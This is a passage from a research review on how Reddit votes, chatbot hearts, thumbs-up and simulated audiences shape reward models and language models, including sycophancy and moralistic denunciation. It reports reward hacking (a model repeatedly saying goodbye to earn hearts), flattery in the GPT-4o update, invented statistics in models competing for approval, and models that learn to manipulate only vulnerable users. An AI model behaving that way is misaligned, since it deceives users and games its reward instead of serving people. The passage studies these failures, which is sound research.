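Movva and colleagues describe the critical stance as the opposite of sycophancy. That is plausible, since a flatterer would avoid telling someone that a plan could hurt people. But moral performance can also be critical and emphasize harm. All three of these replies to the man who refused to pay his brother's rent do so:

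| Reply | Target of the criticism | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "An eviction could keep your brother from renting for years. Could you pay the landlord directly?" | The man's decision | Useful disagreement |
| "You let your own brother face eviction. That is disgraceful." | The man's character | Moral performance without flattery |
| "Your brother is a leech who will bleed you dry." | The brother's character | Moral performance that flatters the man |

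Three tests would help separate these readings:

- **Target:** If voters value honesty toward the person asking, criticism of that person should win more often than criticism of someone else in the story.
- **Grounds:** Among replies that say the man was wrong, the auditor can compare those that explain a specific consequence with those that attack his character. If voters favor the attacks, honesty alone doesn't explain their votes.
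- **Facts:** The auditor can change the story so that the brother has savings and faces no eviction, then rescore the same replies. A reward model that has learned to recognize sound criticism should now give the critical replies lower scores relative to the others. If their advantage stays the same, it has probably learned to reward the tone.

The broader comparison also included replies that discuss systemic injustice, equity or power dynamics, but Movva and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Reddit voters responded to them. Even a clear preference would need careful interpretation, because people can favor or reject a reply based on whether its moral theme is relevant to the prompt. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. Movva and colleagues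 found that these answers often brought up sustainability where it didn't belong, for example in reply to someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event.

### Why the Reddit results may understate moral effects

None of the 25 features the method found on Reddit concerns moral language, which is unsurprising given the choice of communities. SHP's creators looked for subreddits where answers rest on something more objective than personal experience, which favors cooking and science over family disputes. Movva and colleagues also used at most 1,000 pairs per subreddit, so they took only a small sample of any community devoted to moral argument.

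Mixing subjects can make a real preference look weaker. Suppose condemning replies win 60% of the time in moral disputes and 50% elsewhere. If a quarter of the pairs in which only one reply condemns come from moral disputes, the overall win rate is only 52.5%.

The method can also miss uncommon differences between replies, because the autoencoder has only 32 features to cover them all. On Reddit, these features predicted winners with a score of 0.717, while a reward model scored 0.833 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The features therefore missed about a third of what the reward model could predict, which could include moral language.

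The method finds moral talk when a dataset contains enough of it. In Community Alignment, answers that left out social and systemic criticism won by 12 points, and practical answers that avoided turning the question into an ethical or political critique won by 36. The lack of moral features on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that voters there don't care about moral style.

A focused audit could use the two SHP subreddits with the most argument, r/changemyview (41,646 pairs) and r/askphilosophy (11,592 pairs). Detecting a 53% win rate in r/changemyview would require at least 5% of its pairs to differ on the sign if the pairs were independent, or about 9% after the correction for related pairs. For r/askphilosophy, the figures are 19% and 34%, so that subreddit could probably reveal only large effects or common signs.

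The auditor should first remove posts that don't raise a moral question, which will shrink both samples. Almost every reply on r/changemyview will be critical, because replies there argue against the poster's view. The subreddit is therefore good for testing which kind of criticism voters prefer, but poor for testing whether they like criticism at all. The results may not apply to personal disputes. To test those, the auditor would need threads from a community such as r/AmItheAsshole.

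### Rewriting replies and rescoring them

A feature can predict which response wins even if it doesn't affect the reward model, which may respond to something that usually accompanies it. To test this, the auditor changes only that feature and checks whether the reward changes. For example, the auditor could replace "That is disgraceful" with "I think that was wrong" and keep the facts, verdict and length the same.

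Language models can easily rewrite a response to change one feature, but they also tidy the text. *RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem with a trivial feature, whether a response starts with a vowel. One response started with a vowel, contained typos and got a reward of −7.6. The rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and got −5.6, so starting with a consonant seemed to add 2 points. When the model rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, which showed that the whole gain had come from correcting the typos.

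The solution is to compare the first rewrite with a second rewrite made from it, since the model has tidied both. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 movie reviews cost about $60.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. When GPT-4o suggested reasons for three reward models' choices, only 35% to 38% of its suggestions passed both tests. A plausible explanation based on reading two responses is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one test.

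People should judge the rewritten pairs too, because a reward model's preference for one version may be justified. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 rewritten pairs for five features, including jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The tested models' preferences differed from the majority human judgment on about 40% of the pairs.

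Their results also show why an audit should cover the reward model as well as the labels, since reward models can evidently turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a much stronger preference. In a sample of the training data, responses with jargon won only 54.4% of the time against responses without it. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

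The prompt can affect a reward model's score as much as the reply does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models on social bias, safety and moral judgment in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. One 70-billion-parameter model picked the morally acceptable action in 39% of matched short pairs when the prompt was a generic question, and in 99.6% when the prompt stated the task. An auditor should therefore use the original Reddit post as the prompt and repeat the test with a few different wordings.

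A high rank on a general benchmark does not replace this test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models and found that those with higher RewardBench scores tended to stereotype less by race but, if anything, more by gender. The rank correlation between RewardBench score and avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and −0.37 for gender. The study did not test moral performance, but RewardBench could be equally uninformative about that.

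Some of a reward model's preferences may not come from the votes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' answers to opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. The models tended to rank the groups similarly by how closely their answers matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and prompts that asked for a particular group's views did not remove the bias. Shared training data or similar base models could explain this similarity. The auditor can test whether a preference comes from the votes by training a second reward model from the same base on SHP's cooking pairs. If the second model favors denunciation as strongly as the first, votes on moral arguments are probably not the source.

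Even a clear result from rescoring describes only the reward model, and a language model trained on its scores may behave differently.

### Repairing the labels

If the audit finds a harmful preference, the developer can change the labels responsible for it. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. In most of the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, one response properly refused and the other gave an unsafe answer, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

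The team reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its results on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably change. The experiment shows that changing a small, well-chosen set of labels can have a large effect.

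Reversing labels is riskier for moral disputes because a harsh condemnation is sometimes deserved, whereas developers can usually agree that a model should refuse to help with a serious crime. The developer would need people to read each pair first, and should keep the original label if the condemnation fits the facts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs instead. They kept the response that people had preferred, rewrote the rejected one to contain more of an unwanted feature, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the first. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favored sycophantic answers less than people did and the training lowered that preference further.

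For moral disputes, the developer could pair a careful reply that won the vote with a version of the losing reply that attacks someone's character. This adds training examples against empty denunciation without reversing any votes. The developer should then repeat the rescoring test and include cases that deserve strong condemnation, to check that the reward model hasn't learned to penalize it everywhere.

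## What happens to models trained on votes and engagement

Researchers have to train a language model and compare its answers before and after to see how votes and engagement change them, because audits of labels and reward models can't show this. *WorldPM* reported gains in creative writing and coding from a reward model first trained on votes, but it didn't test moral disputes. A few other teams have trained models on votes, likes and similar reactions and then looked for side effects.

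### Training on Reddit scores

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) wanted models to match their tone and humor to a conversation. They used Reddit scores as evidence of what readers find fitting. Their data contained about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities. They labeled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score.

This rule is meant to adjust for community size, but does so crudely. A reply with 300 points fails if its parent has 1,000. A reply with no votes has a score of 1, so it passes if its parent has 1 or 2. Scott and Roberts also don't describe any correction for posting time.

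A reward model with about 1 billion parameters was trained to predict whether a comment was labeled rewarding, using the text of the comment, the post and nearby comments. It predicted the label correctly for 70.8% of the comments held back for testing. Given one rewarding and one non-rewarding comment, it would rank them correctly about 75% of the time.

Scott and Roberts then used the reward model's scores to train six language models through reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of each model, one using ordinary chatbot conversations from UltraChat and the other using Reddit conversations. Reddit could influence the UltraChat version only through the reward model.

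| Test | After training on ordinary chat | After training on Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Humor recognition | Rose in all 6 models | Rose in all 6 |
| Toxicity | Fell in 5, rose in 1 | Fell in 3, rose in 3 |
| Sycophancy | Fell in 5, rose in 1 | Fell in 2, rose in 4 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | Fell in all 6 | Fell in all 6 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | Fell in all 6 | Fell in 3, rose in 3 |

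The humor gains were small. Scores started between 0.489 and 0.512, and none rose by more than 0.029. If half of the test items were jokes, every model still scored close to chance. The MMLU losses were also small: no more than 1 percentage point after training on ordinary chat and 3 points after training on Reddit text.

Training on votes lowered toxicity in some cases and raised it in others. When models trained on ordinary chat, their average toxicity score fell from 0.073 to 0.050, or about 31%. When they trained on Reddit text, toxicity rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA 8B but fell in all three Pythia models. The same reward model guided both versions, so the training conversations also affected toxicity.

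Sycophancy fell most in the Falcon models. Falcon 7B's score dropped from 0.470 to 0.355 with ordinary chat and to 0.210 with Reddit text. The drop with Reddit text would fit Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit users preferred critical replies. But the Pythia models scored near zero throughout, and the overall change with ordinary chat was not statistically significant. A model can also become less sycophantic while engaging in more moral performance, for example by denouncing users instead of flattering them.

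### Did factuality fall?

Scott and Roberts conclude that their method reduced factuality in every condition, and that the cause lies in the votes themselves. Their TruthfulQA results support only part of this. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Model | Before | After ordinary chat | After Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
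| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

As the paper states, truthfulness fell in all six models after training on ordinary chat. After training on Reddit text, truthfulness scores rose in all three Pythia models, but the models may not have become more truthful. Pythia 1B has about 14 times as many parameters as Pythia 70M, yet their scores after this training differ by only 0.001. Both may have learned the same habit, such as giving very short answers, that happened to score well on the test.

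The paper doesn't explain how these negative scores were calculated. If they measure how likely a model is to produce the test's true answers word for word, a fall might only mean that the model now phrases things differently. The comparison would then need to include the false answers to show whether the model had come to favor them.

Scott and Roberts compared each trained model only with its untrained version, not with a model trained by the same algorithm on shuffled labels. Some of the loss in truthfulness and some of the drop in toxicity could therefore come from reinforcement learning with any small reward model. They argue that training didn't simply erase knowledge, because MMLU scores barely moved. That argument is weak for the Pythia models, which scored at or below the guessing level of 25% on MMLU from the start.

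### Why better predictions made a worse reward

Scott and Roberts trained another reward model that also received each comment's subreddit, date and time. It predicted the labels better, ranking a rewarding comment above a non-rewarding one 77% of the time instead of 75%. But training Falcon 1B on this reward raised its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100 and its sycophancy from 0.482 to 0.593. Training on the text-only reward had lowered them to 0.041 and 0.383.

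They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that works only in its training data. Suppose 70% of replies in a joke subreddit are labeled rewarding, but only 40% in a legal one. A reward model can predict many labels from the subreddit alone, without learning much about what makes a reply good. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model can change only its reply, not the subreddit or the time of posting.

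The shortcut explains why the extra accuracy was useless. The reward model may have caused harm because it had learned less about wording. Ordinary chat prompts also have no subreddit or posting time, so the reward model may have been scoring input unlike its training data.

Scott and Roberts tried this on only two models, so the evidence is limited. Pythia 1B did worse on humor and stereotyping than it did with the text-only reward, but its sycophancy was slightly lower. Its toxicity score was −0.018, the only negative one in the paper and possibly an error. Even so, the Falcon result suggests that choosing a reward model by how well it predicts votes can be risky.

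### Popular tweets in pretraining

Engagement can also shape a model through the raw text it is trained on. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models that could already follow instructions and trained them further on tweets. They defined popularity as the total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, while their control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. Every model then received the same short instruction tuning.

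They also trained Llama 3 8B on a random sample of tweets, which is closer to what a developer would get without selecting by engagement:

| Test of Llama 3 8B | Before | Long, ignored tweets | Random tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

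The gap between the two extreme sets overstates the effect of selecting popular tweets. Random tweets account for 71% of that gap in the long-text test and 73% in the harmful-instructions test, but only 36% on the science questions, so selection seems to have done more damage there. Many of the wrong answers came from models that answered without reasoning first.

Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Choosing tweets only by popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for choosing only short ones. Shortness raised the risk score on harmful instructions more, by 28.6 points compared with 6.4 for popularity.

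The damage depended on the model and on the share of popular tweets in the added text. When 20% of that text was short, popular tweets and the rest was long, ignored ones, Llama 3 8B scored within one point of the control on all three tests. Qwen3 4B lost only 3.9 points on the science questions and 0.8 on long texts, even when all the added text was popular tweets. A pretraining corpus like Dolma, in which 3% of the text comes from Reddit, is far from that extreme.

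The popular tweets were also more negative and angrier. Their average negative-sentiment score was 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.058 for the control tweets, and their anger score was 0.016, compared with 0.003. These differences could come from length as well as popularity.

After training on popular tweets, Llama 3 8B gave more answers associated with psychopathy on a multiple-choice personality test. It scored 75.7, compared with 39.7 after training on the control tweets and 2.2 before training on either. The score didn't rise steadily with the share of popular tweets, since an equal mix of the two gave 29.4, lower than the control tweets alone. Qwen3 4B scored 2.1 after training on the popular tweets and 0.8 after the control tweets.

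Xing and colleagues warn against applying their results to Reddit, where threads have topics and comments can contain long arguments. Their experiment is good evidence that heavy training on short, popular tweets can harm some models' reasoning. They did not test how those models discuss right and wrong.

### Training on "love" reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested an engagement signal on real users: the heart that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a reward model on 1 million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, and raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% to give the model enough of them to learn from. A message without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it.

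The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but they weighted predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Meta gave each version to a random group of users, and each group sent at least 1 million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
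|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The reward did get users to give more hearts, but the 28% rise was from such a low rate that it came to only 28 more per 100,000 messages. Over the same number of messages, the model said "bye" about 2,080 more times.

The farewells are reward hacking, in which a model exploits a quirk of the reward instead of doing what its developers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could be a serious loss when the chatbot has heard only one side of a moral dispute.

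The drop in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28, measured in Bradley-Terry scores, corresponds to about a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the answer from the model trained without hearts. Han and colleagues describe the drop as 16%, but that percentage has little meaning because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Training on hearts therefore seems to have encouraged warmth more than outrage, probably because the hearts came from the person in the conversation and not from an audience. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

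### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested models that compete for an audience. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

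They used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems. These are the results with text feedback:

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Numbers in speeches that weren't in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
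| Numbers in social media posts that weren't in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts that encouraged unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper reports that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6% after training, from about 17 posts with invented numbers in 1,024 to 49. After the same training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against posts by its untrained version. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of invented numbers fell by 29%, so competition for likes did not always make the models less accurate.

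Populist language is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring moral performance. GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "fight for the people". In one example, the model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution" before training, and as standing against the "radical progressive left's assault" on it afterward. This is moral talk aimed at winning approval, though populist language increased by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A campaign speech is supposed to win votes, so the result may not apply to a model giving someone advice.

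El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by 14% to 25% of its starting rate. Invented numbers on social media rose in only one of four cases, so this finding depends heavily on the simulated audience.

The study's main weakness is its audiences. Some of the original 20 characters came from fiction, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and a single language model made all their choices. El and Zou tested real people only on sales pitches, where participants chose the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time. Real readers might recognize an invented number and vote against the post.

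### GPT-4o and private feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

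The thumbs data were probably only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI published no test of the update without the thumbs reward. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update without testing it for sycophancy. A developer can easily miss sycophancy when it both trains a model on approval and uses approval to judge whether the training worked.

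Training on votes and engagement may not account for all sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. On posts where r/AmItheAsshole had blamed the poster, the model offered emotional validation in 4.7% of its answers before supervised fine-tuning and 62.0% after it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, so this increase occurred without any comparison of which answers people preferred.

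Thumbs and hearts come from the person the model is answering, so they create more pressure to flatter that person, while Reddit votes create more pressure to impress bystanders. A chatbot can also adapt to each user, while everyone in a Reddit thread reads the same comment. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on reactions from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

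An invented example shows how a model can raise its approval rate by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose an ordinary reply gets a thumbs-up from half of all users, while a manipulative reply gets one from 90% of the vulnerable 2% and from 10% of everyone else. A model that manipulates everyone lowers its approval rate from 50% to 11.6%, but a model that manipulates only the vulnerable users raises it to 50.8%. In a public thread, everyone sees the same comment, so the manipulative one would lose. Public votes therefore give some protection against manipulation aimed at a small minority, but none against a performance that most of the community enjoys.

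### Did anyone measure moral performance?

None of these studies measured moral performance. Scott and Roberts used labels from public votes, which is close to the right training signal, but they tested for toxicity and sycophancy. A morally performative sentence such as "Anyone with a shred of decency would have paid" could score low on both. Their other tests covered humor, sentiment, stereotypes and knowledge. El and Zou measured something closer to moral performance, but in political speeches and with simulated voters.

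*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared how different models explain their moral judgments. Models trained on human preferences used a wider range of words about rights, dignity and fairness than base models or models tuned for coding. The paper attributes this mainly to preference training. Such training may teach models to sound morally serious, whether or not their judgments improve. However, the preferences weren't Reddit votes, and models from different families differ in many other ways.

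### The missing experiment

To find out whether votes cause moral performance, researchers would need to train identical models on the same replies and change only the labels. One set of labels would come from votes and another from people who had discussed the replies. The numbers below are suggestions:

1. Collect 3,000 pairs of Reddit replies to moral disputes, with both replies in a pair answering the same post. Use the timestamp rule to choose them.
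2. Show each pair to five people without the scores, usernames or posting times. Each person privately records which reply shows better judgment. The five then discuss the pair and vote again in private.
3. Train four reward models from the same starting point. Give one the vote labels, one the majority of the panel's first judgments, one the majority after discussion, and one random labels.
4. Use each reward model to train copies of the same language model, with the same prompts and settings. Repeat the training five times, because results vary between runs.
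5. Ask every trained model the same new moral questions, and have other people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The random labels would show what reinforcement learning does by itself, a comparison *KARMA* lacks. The panel's first judgments would show whether any difference comes from discussion or from replacing Reddit voters with a panel. If each pair takes 15 minutes, the panels would need 3,750 hours of work, which would cost $75,000 at $20 an hour.

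Researchers should begin with a few hundred pairs to see how often the panels disagree with the votes. At 70% agreement, 900 of the 3,000 labels will differ. At 95%, only 150 will, and the two models will probably end up very similar.

The test questions should come from outside Reddit and include cases that deserve strong condemnation. Some questions should appear in two versions that differ in one important fact. Raters would look for the same signs as the annotators in a label audit and, like them, record their own verdicts. Some raters should have relevant experience, for example as mediators.

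As in a label audit, detecting a 55% rate takes about 780 independent comparisons, and differences between training runs would raise that number. The researchers should also compare models that have moved equally far from their starting point, because a model trained harder on its reward may show any bias more strongly.

Automatic tests could supplement the raters. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) checks whether a model's verdict changes when the order of the options is reversed, and whether the verdict favors the person telling the story. The paper treats the reversal test as a measure of consistency only, since a model that condemns everyone would pass it.

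Votes would be the likely cause if the vote-trained model showed more moral performance than both the panel-trained models and the model trained on random labels. If it differed only from the model trained on the panel's labels after discussion, the benefit would come from deliberation, and quick judgments by paid raters would be no better than votes. If the vote-trained reward model preferred denunciations in the rewriting test but the language model's answers stayed the same, the bias would be real but too weak to survive the rest of training.

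## Signals that could replace or correct votes

Panel discussions are expensive compared with votes, which cost almost nothing. A developer who distrusts votes can reverse suspicious labels, ask people what they want to see, use different judges, or combine judgments differently.

### Votes, gatekeepers and experts

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of signal in seven fields, including coding, law, journalism and humor. Community votes add up the reactions of many readers. In a gatekeeper verdict, a decision-maker accepts or rejects a text, such as an answer on Stack Overflow. In expert curation, editors or judges pick the best few texts from a larger pool. The dataset contains 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts.

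The team wanted to know how much of each preference people could put into words. They gave models different information and had them predict which texts people had favored:

- One model used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests.
- Another also used written criteria, such as whether an argument is brief and clear, which a language model applied to each text.
- The full model learned from the texts themselves and people's choices.

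A model's score is the chance that it ranks a favored text above one that wasn't favored, so guessing gives 0.5. The share of the preference that the criteria capture is:

articulated share = (score with written criteria − 0.5) / (full model's score − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria's margin above 0.5 was 57% of the full model's (0.165 / 0.292). Better criteria would probably not close the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the team estimates that it would level off at 0.668. The full model still scored about 0.74 after the team removed the influence of 70 irrelevant clues.

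Across all the fields, community votes were the hardest preferences to put into words, and expert curation was the easiest. In academic publishing, written criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference behind prizes, 61% behind acceptance and 58% behind citations, which the team counts as community votes. The share these criteria missed also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment.

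Stack Overflow and its mathematics counterpart allow a closer comparison, because all three signals concern the same kind of text. A bounty is a number of reputation points that a user offers for an answer and then awards to one of the answers submitted. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Signal | Who decides | Articulated share, Stack Overflow | Articulated share, mathematics site |
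|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Readers | 92% | 74% |
| Accepted answer | The person who asked | 88% | 92% |
| Bounty | The person who offered it | 92% | 90% |

Votes were harder to explain than the other signals on the mathematics site, but not on Stack Overflow. The signals come from different samples of answers, so gaps of a few points between them may mean little.

A preference that is hard to put into words can still be a good one. When two people read the texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, they often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, all good qualities that a list of rules describes poorly. A bias can also be easy to state. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters favored replies that fit the description "answers definitively, with no caveats."

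A developer can therefore use the articulated share to judge whether written criteria could replace the labels, but not whether the labels are worth copying. A checklist for replies about the brother's rent could reward mentioning the unpaid loan without measuring whether the reply gives the loan sensible weight. Nobody knows how much such a checklist would miss, because none of the seven fields is moral advice.

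### Replies that change someone's mind

When a reply in r/changemyview changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains how the view changed. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), a bot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard. Posters who award a delta are admitting they changed their mind, so a delta is probably less likely than a thumbs-up to reward simple agreement.

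Deltas are rare. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted 38,165 deltas among 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, or about 1%.

A missing delta is also weak evidence against a comment, because the poster may never have read it. In *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), posts in which the poster's mind changed received an average of 58 replies before a challenger earned a delta. A developer could treat a comment as unpersuasive only if the poster answered it without awarding a delta, since the poster had at least noticed it. *The language of opinion change on social media* found 504,550 such comments.

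In *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, winning comments were longer than the others, contained more links and examples, and shared more words with the original post. Careful replies often have these features, but so do well-documented one-sided arguments.

*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of delta: those that mark a complete reversal, those that mark a change to part of the original view, and those that only acknowledge a good point. It warns that a yes-or-no signal from one person probably misses smaller changes. The poster's explanation could help a developer tell the three kinds apart.

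*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that comments with deltas tended to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. A model trained on deltas might therefore learn to appeal to what the user already values, even when the user needs to hear a different consideration.

A comment can change someone's mind without judging the situation well. Suppose the man who refused to pay his brother's rent posts that he was right, and a commenter falsely tells him that he will be legally responsible for the debt. He panics, changes his mind and awards the commenter a delta. Another commenter who explains his options accurately but doesn't convince him gets no delta.

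*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) notes that readers can also upvote or downvote the comments that compete for deltas. Researchers could therefore check how often the delta goes to the highest-scoring reply, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Even a strong match would be hard to interpret, because a high score can bring a comment to the poster's attention and a visible delta can attract more votes.

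### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the feature, describes the method. The algorithm predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

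- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- The user intercept measures how generous a particular rater is.
- The two factors place raters and notes on a line. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls these sides "camps".
- The note intercept is the helpfulness that generosity and camps don't explain. A note earns the "helpful" label if its intercept is at least 0.40.

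Nobody tells the algorithm which camp a rater belongs to. It looks for the values that best predict all the ratings together.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty are in camp A, with a factor of +1, and 20 are in camp B, with a factor of −1. Let μ be 0.2 and every user intercept be 0.

| | One-camp note | Two-camp note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from camp A | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from camp B | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
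| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the one-camp note, the formula has to predict 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. An intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5 give these values, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The two-camp note needs a prediction of 0.8 in both camps, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.6. Only the two-camp note has an intercept above 0.40, although both notes have the same overall approval.

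The real algorithm also penalizes large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, so explaining a rating by camp incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. If each penalty is the weight times the squared value, added to the average squared error, the intercepts in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.49, but the two-camp note still passes and the other still fails.

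The one-camp note does worse because its supporters were overrepresented among the raters. If 50 people from each camp had rated the notes, approval from all of camp A and none of camp B would give the same intercept as approval from half of each. In this simplified version without penalties, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ. A note could reach an intercept of 0.40 with 100% approval in one camp and only 20% in the other.

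The same correction could help with moral disputes. If most voters in a thread think family always comes first, the denunciation of the man could win on raw votes even though everyone else dislikes it. The correction would give it a lower intercept. But the calculation requires each person's ratings of many different replies, and Reddit publishes only totals, so a developer would have to recruit raters.

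*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the method outside fact-checking, using the intercept to look for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could agree on. However, according to *Two Fault Lines*, X's version places everyone on a single line. One line could miss that people who divide over politics may divide differently over family loans. Organized groups can also try to manipulate the ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defenses, including detecting cliques of raters and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status.

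### Bland agreement

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the note intercept to train language models. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a new note, calculate the note's expected intercept from those predictions, and use it as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. The paper is a proposal and reports no training run. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation counts, which does not require agreement between camps.)

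Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the intercept would soon settle on safe, bland writing. They suggest also rewarding the model for trying a new style or line of research. They also warn that a model could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced to everyone but are wrong.

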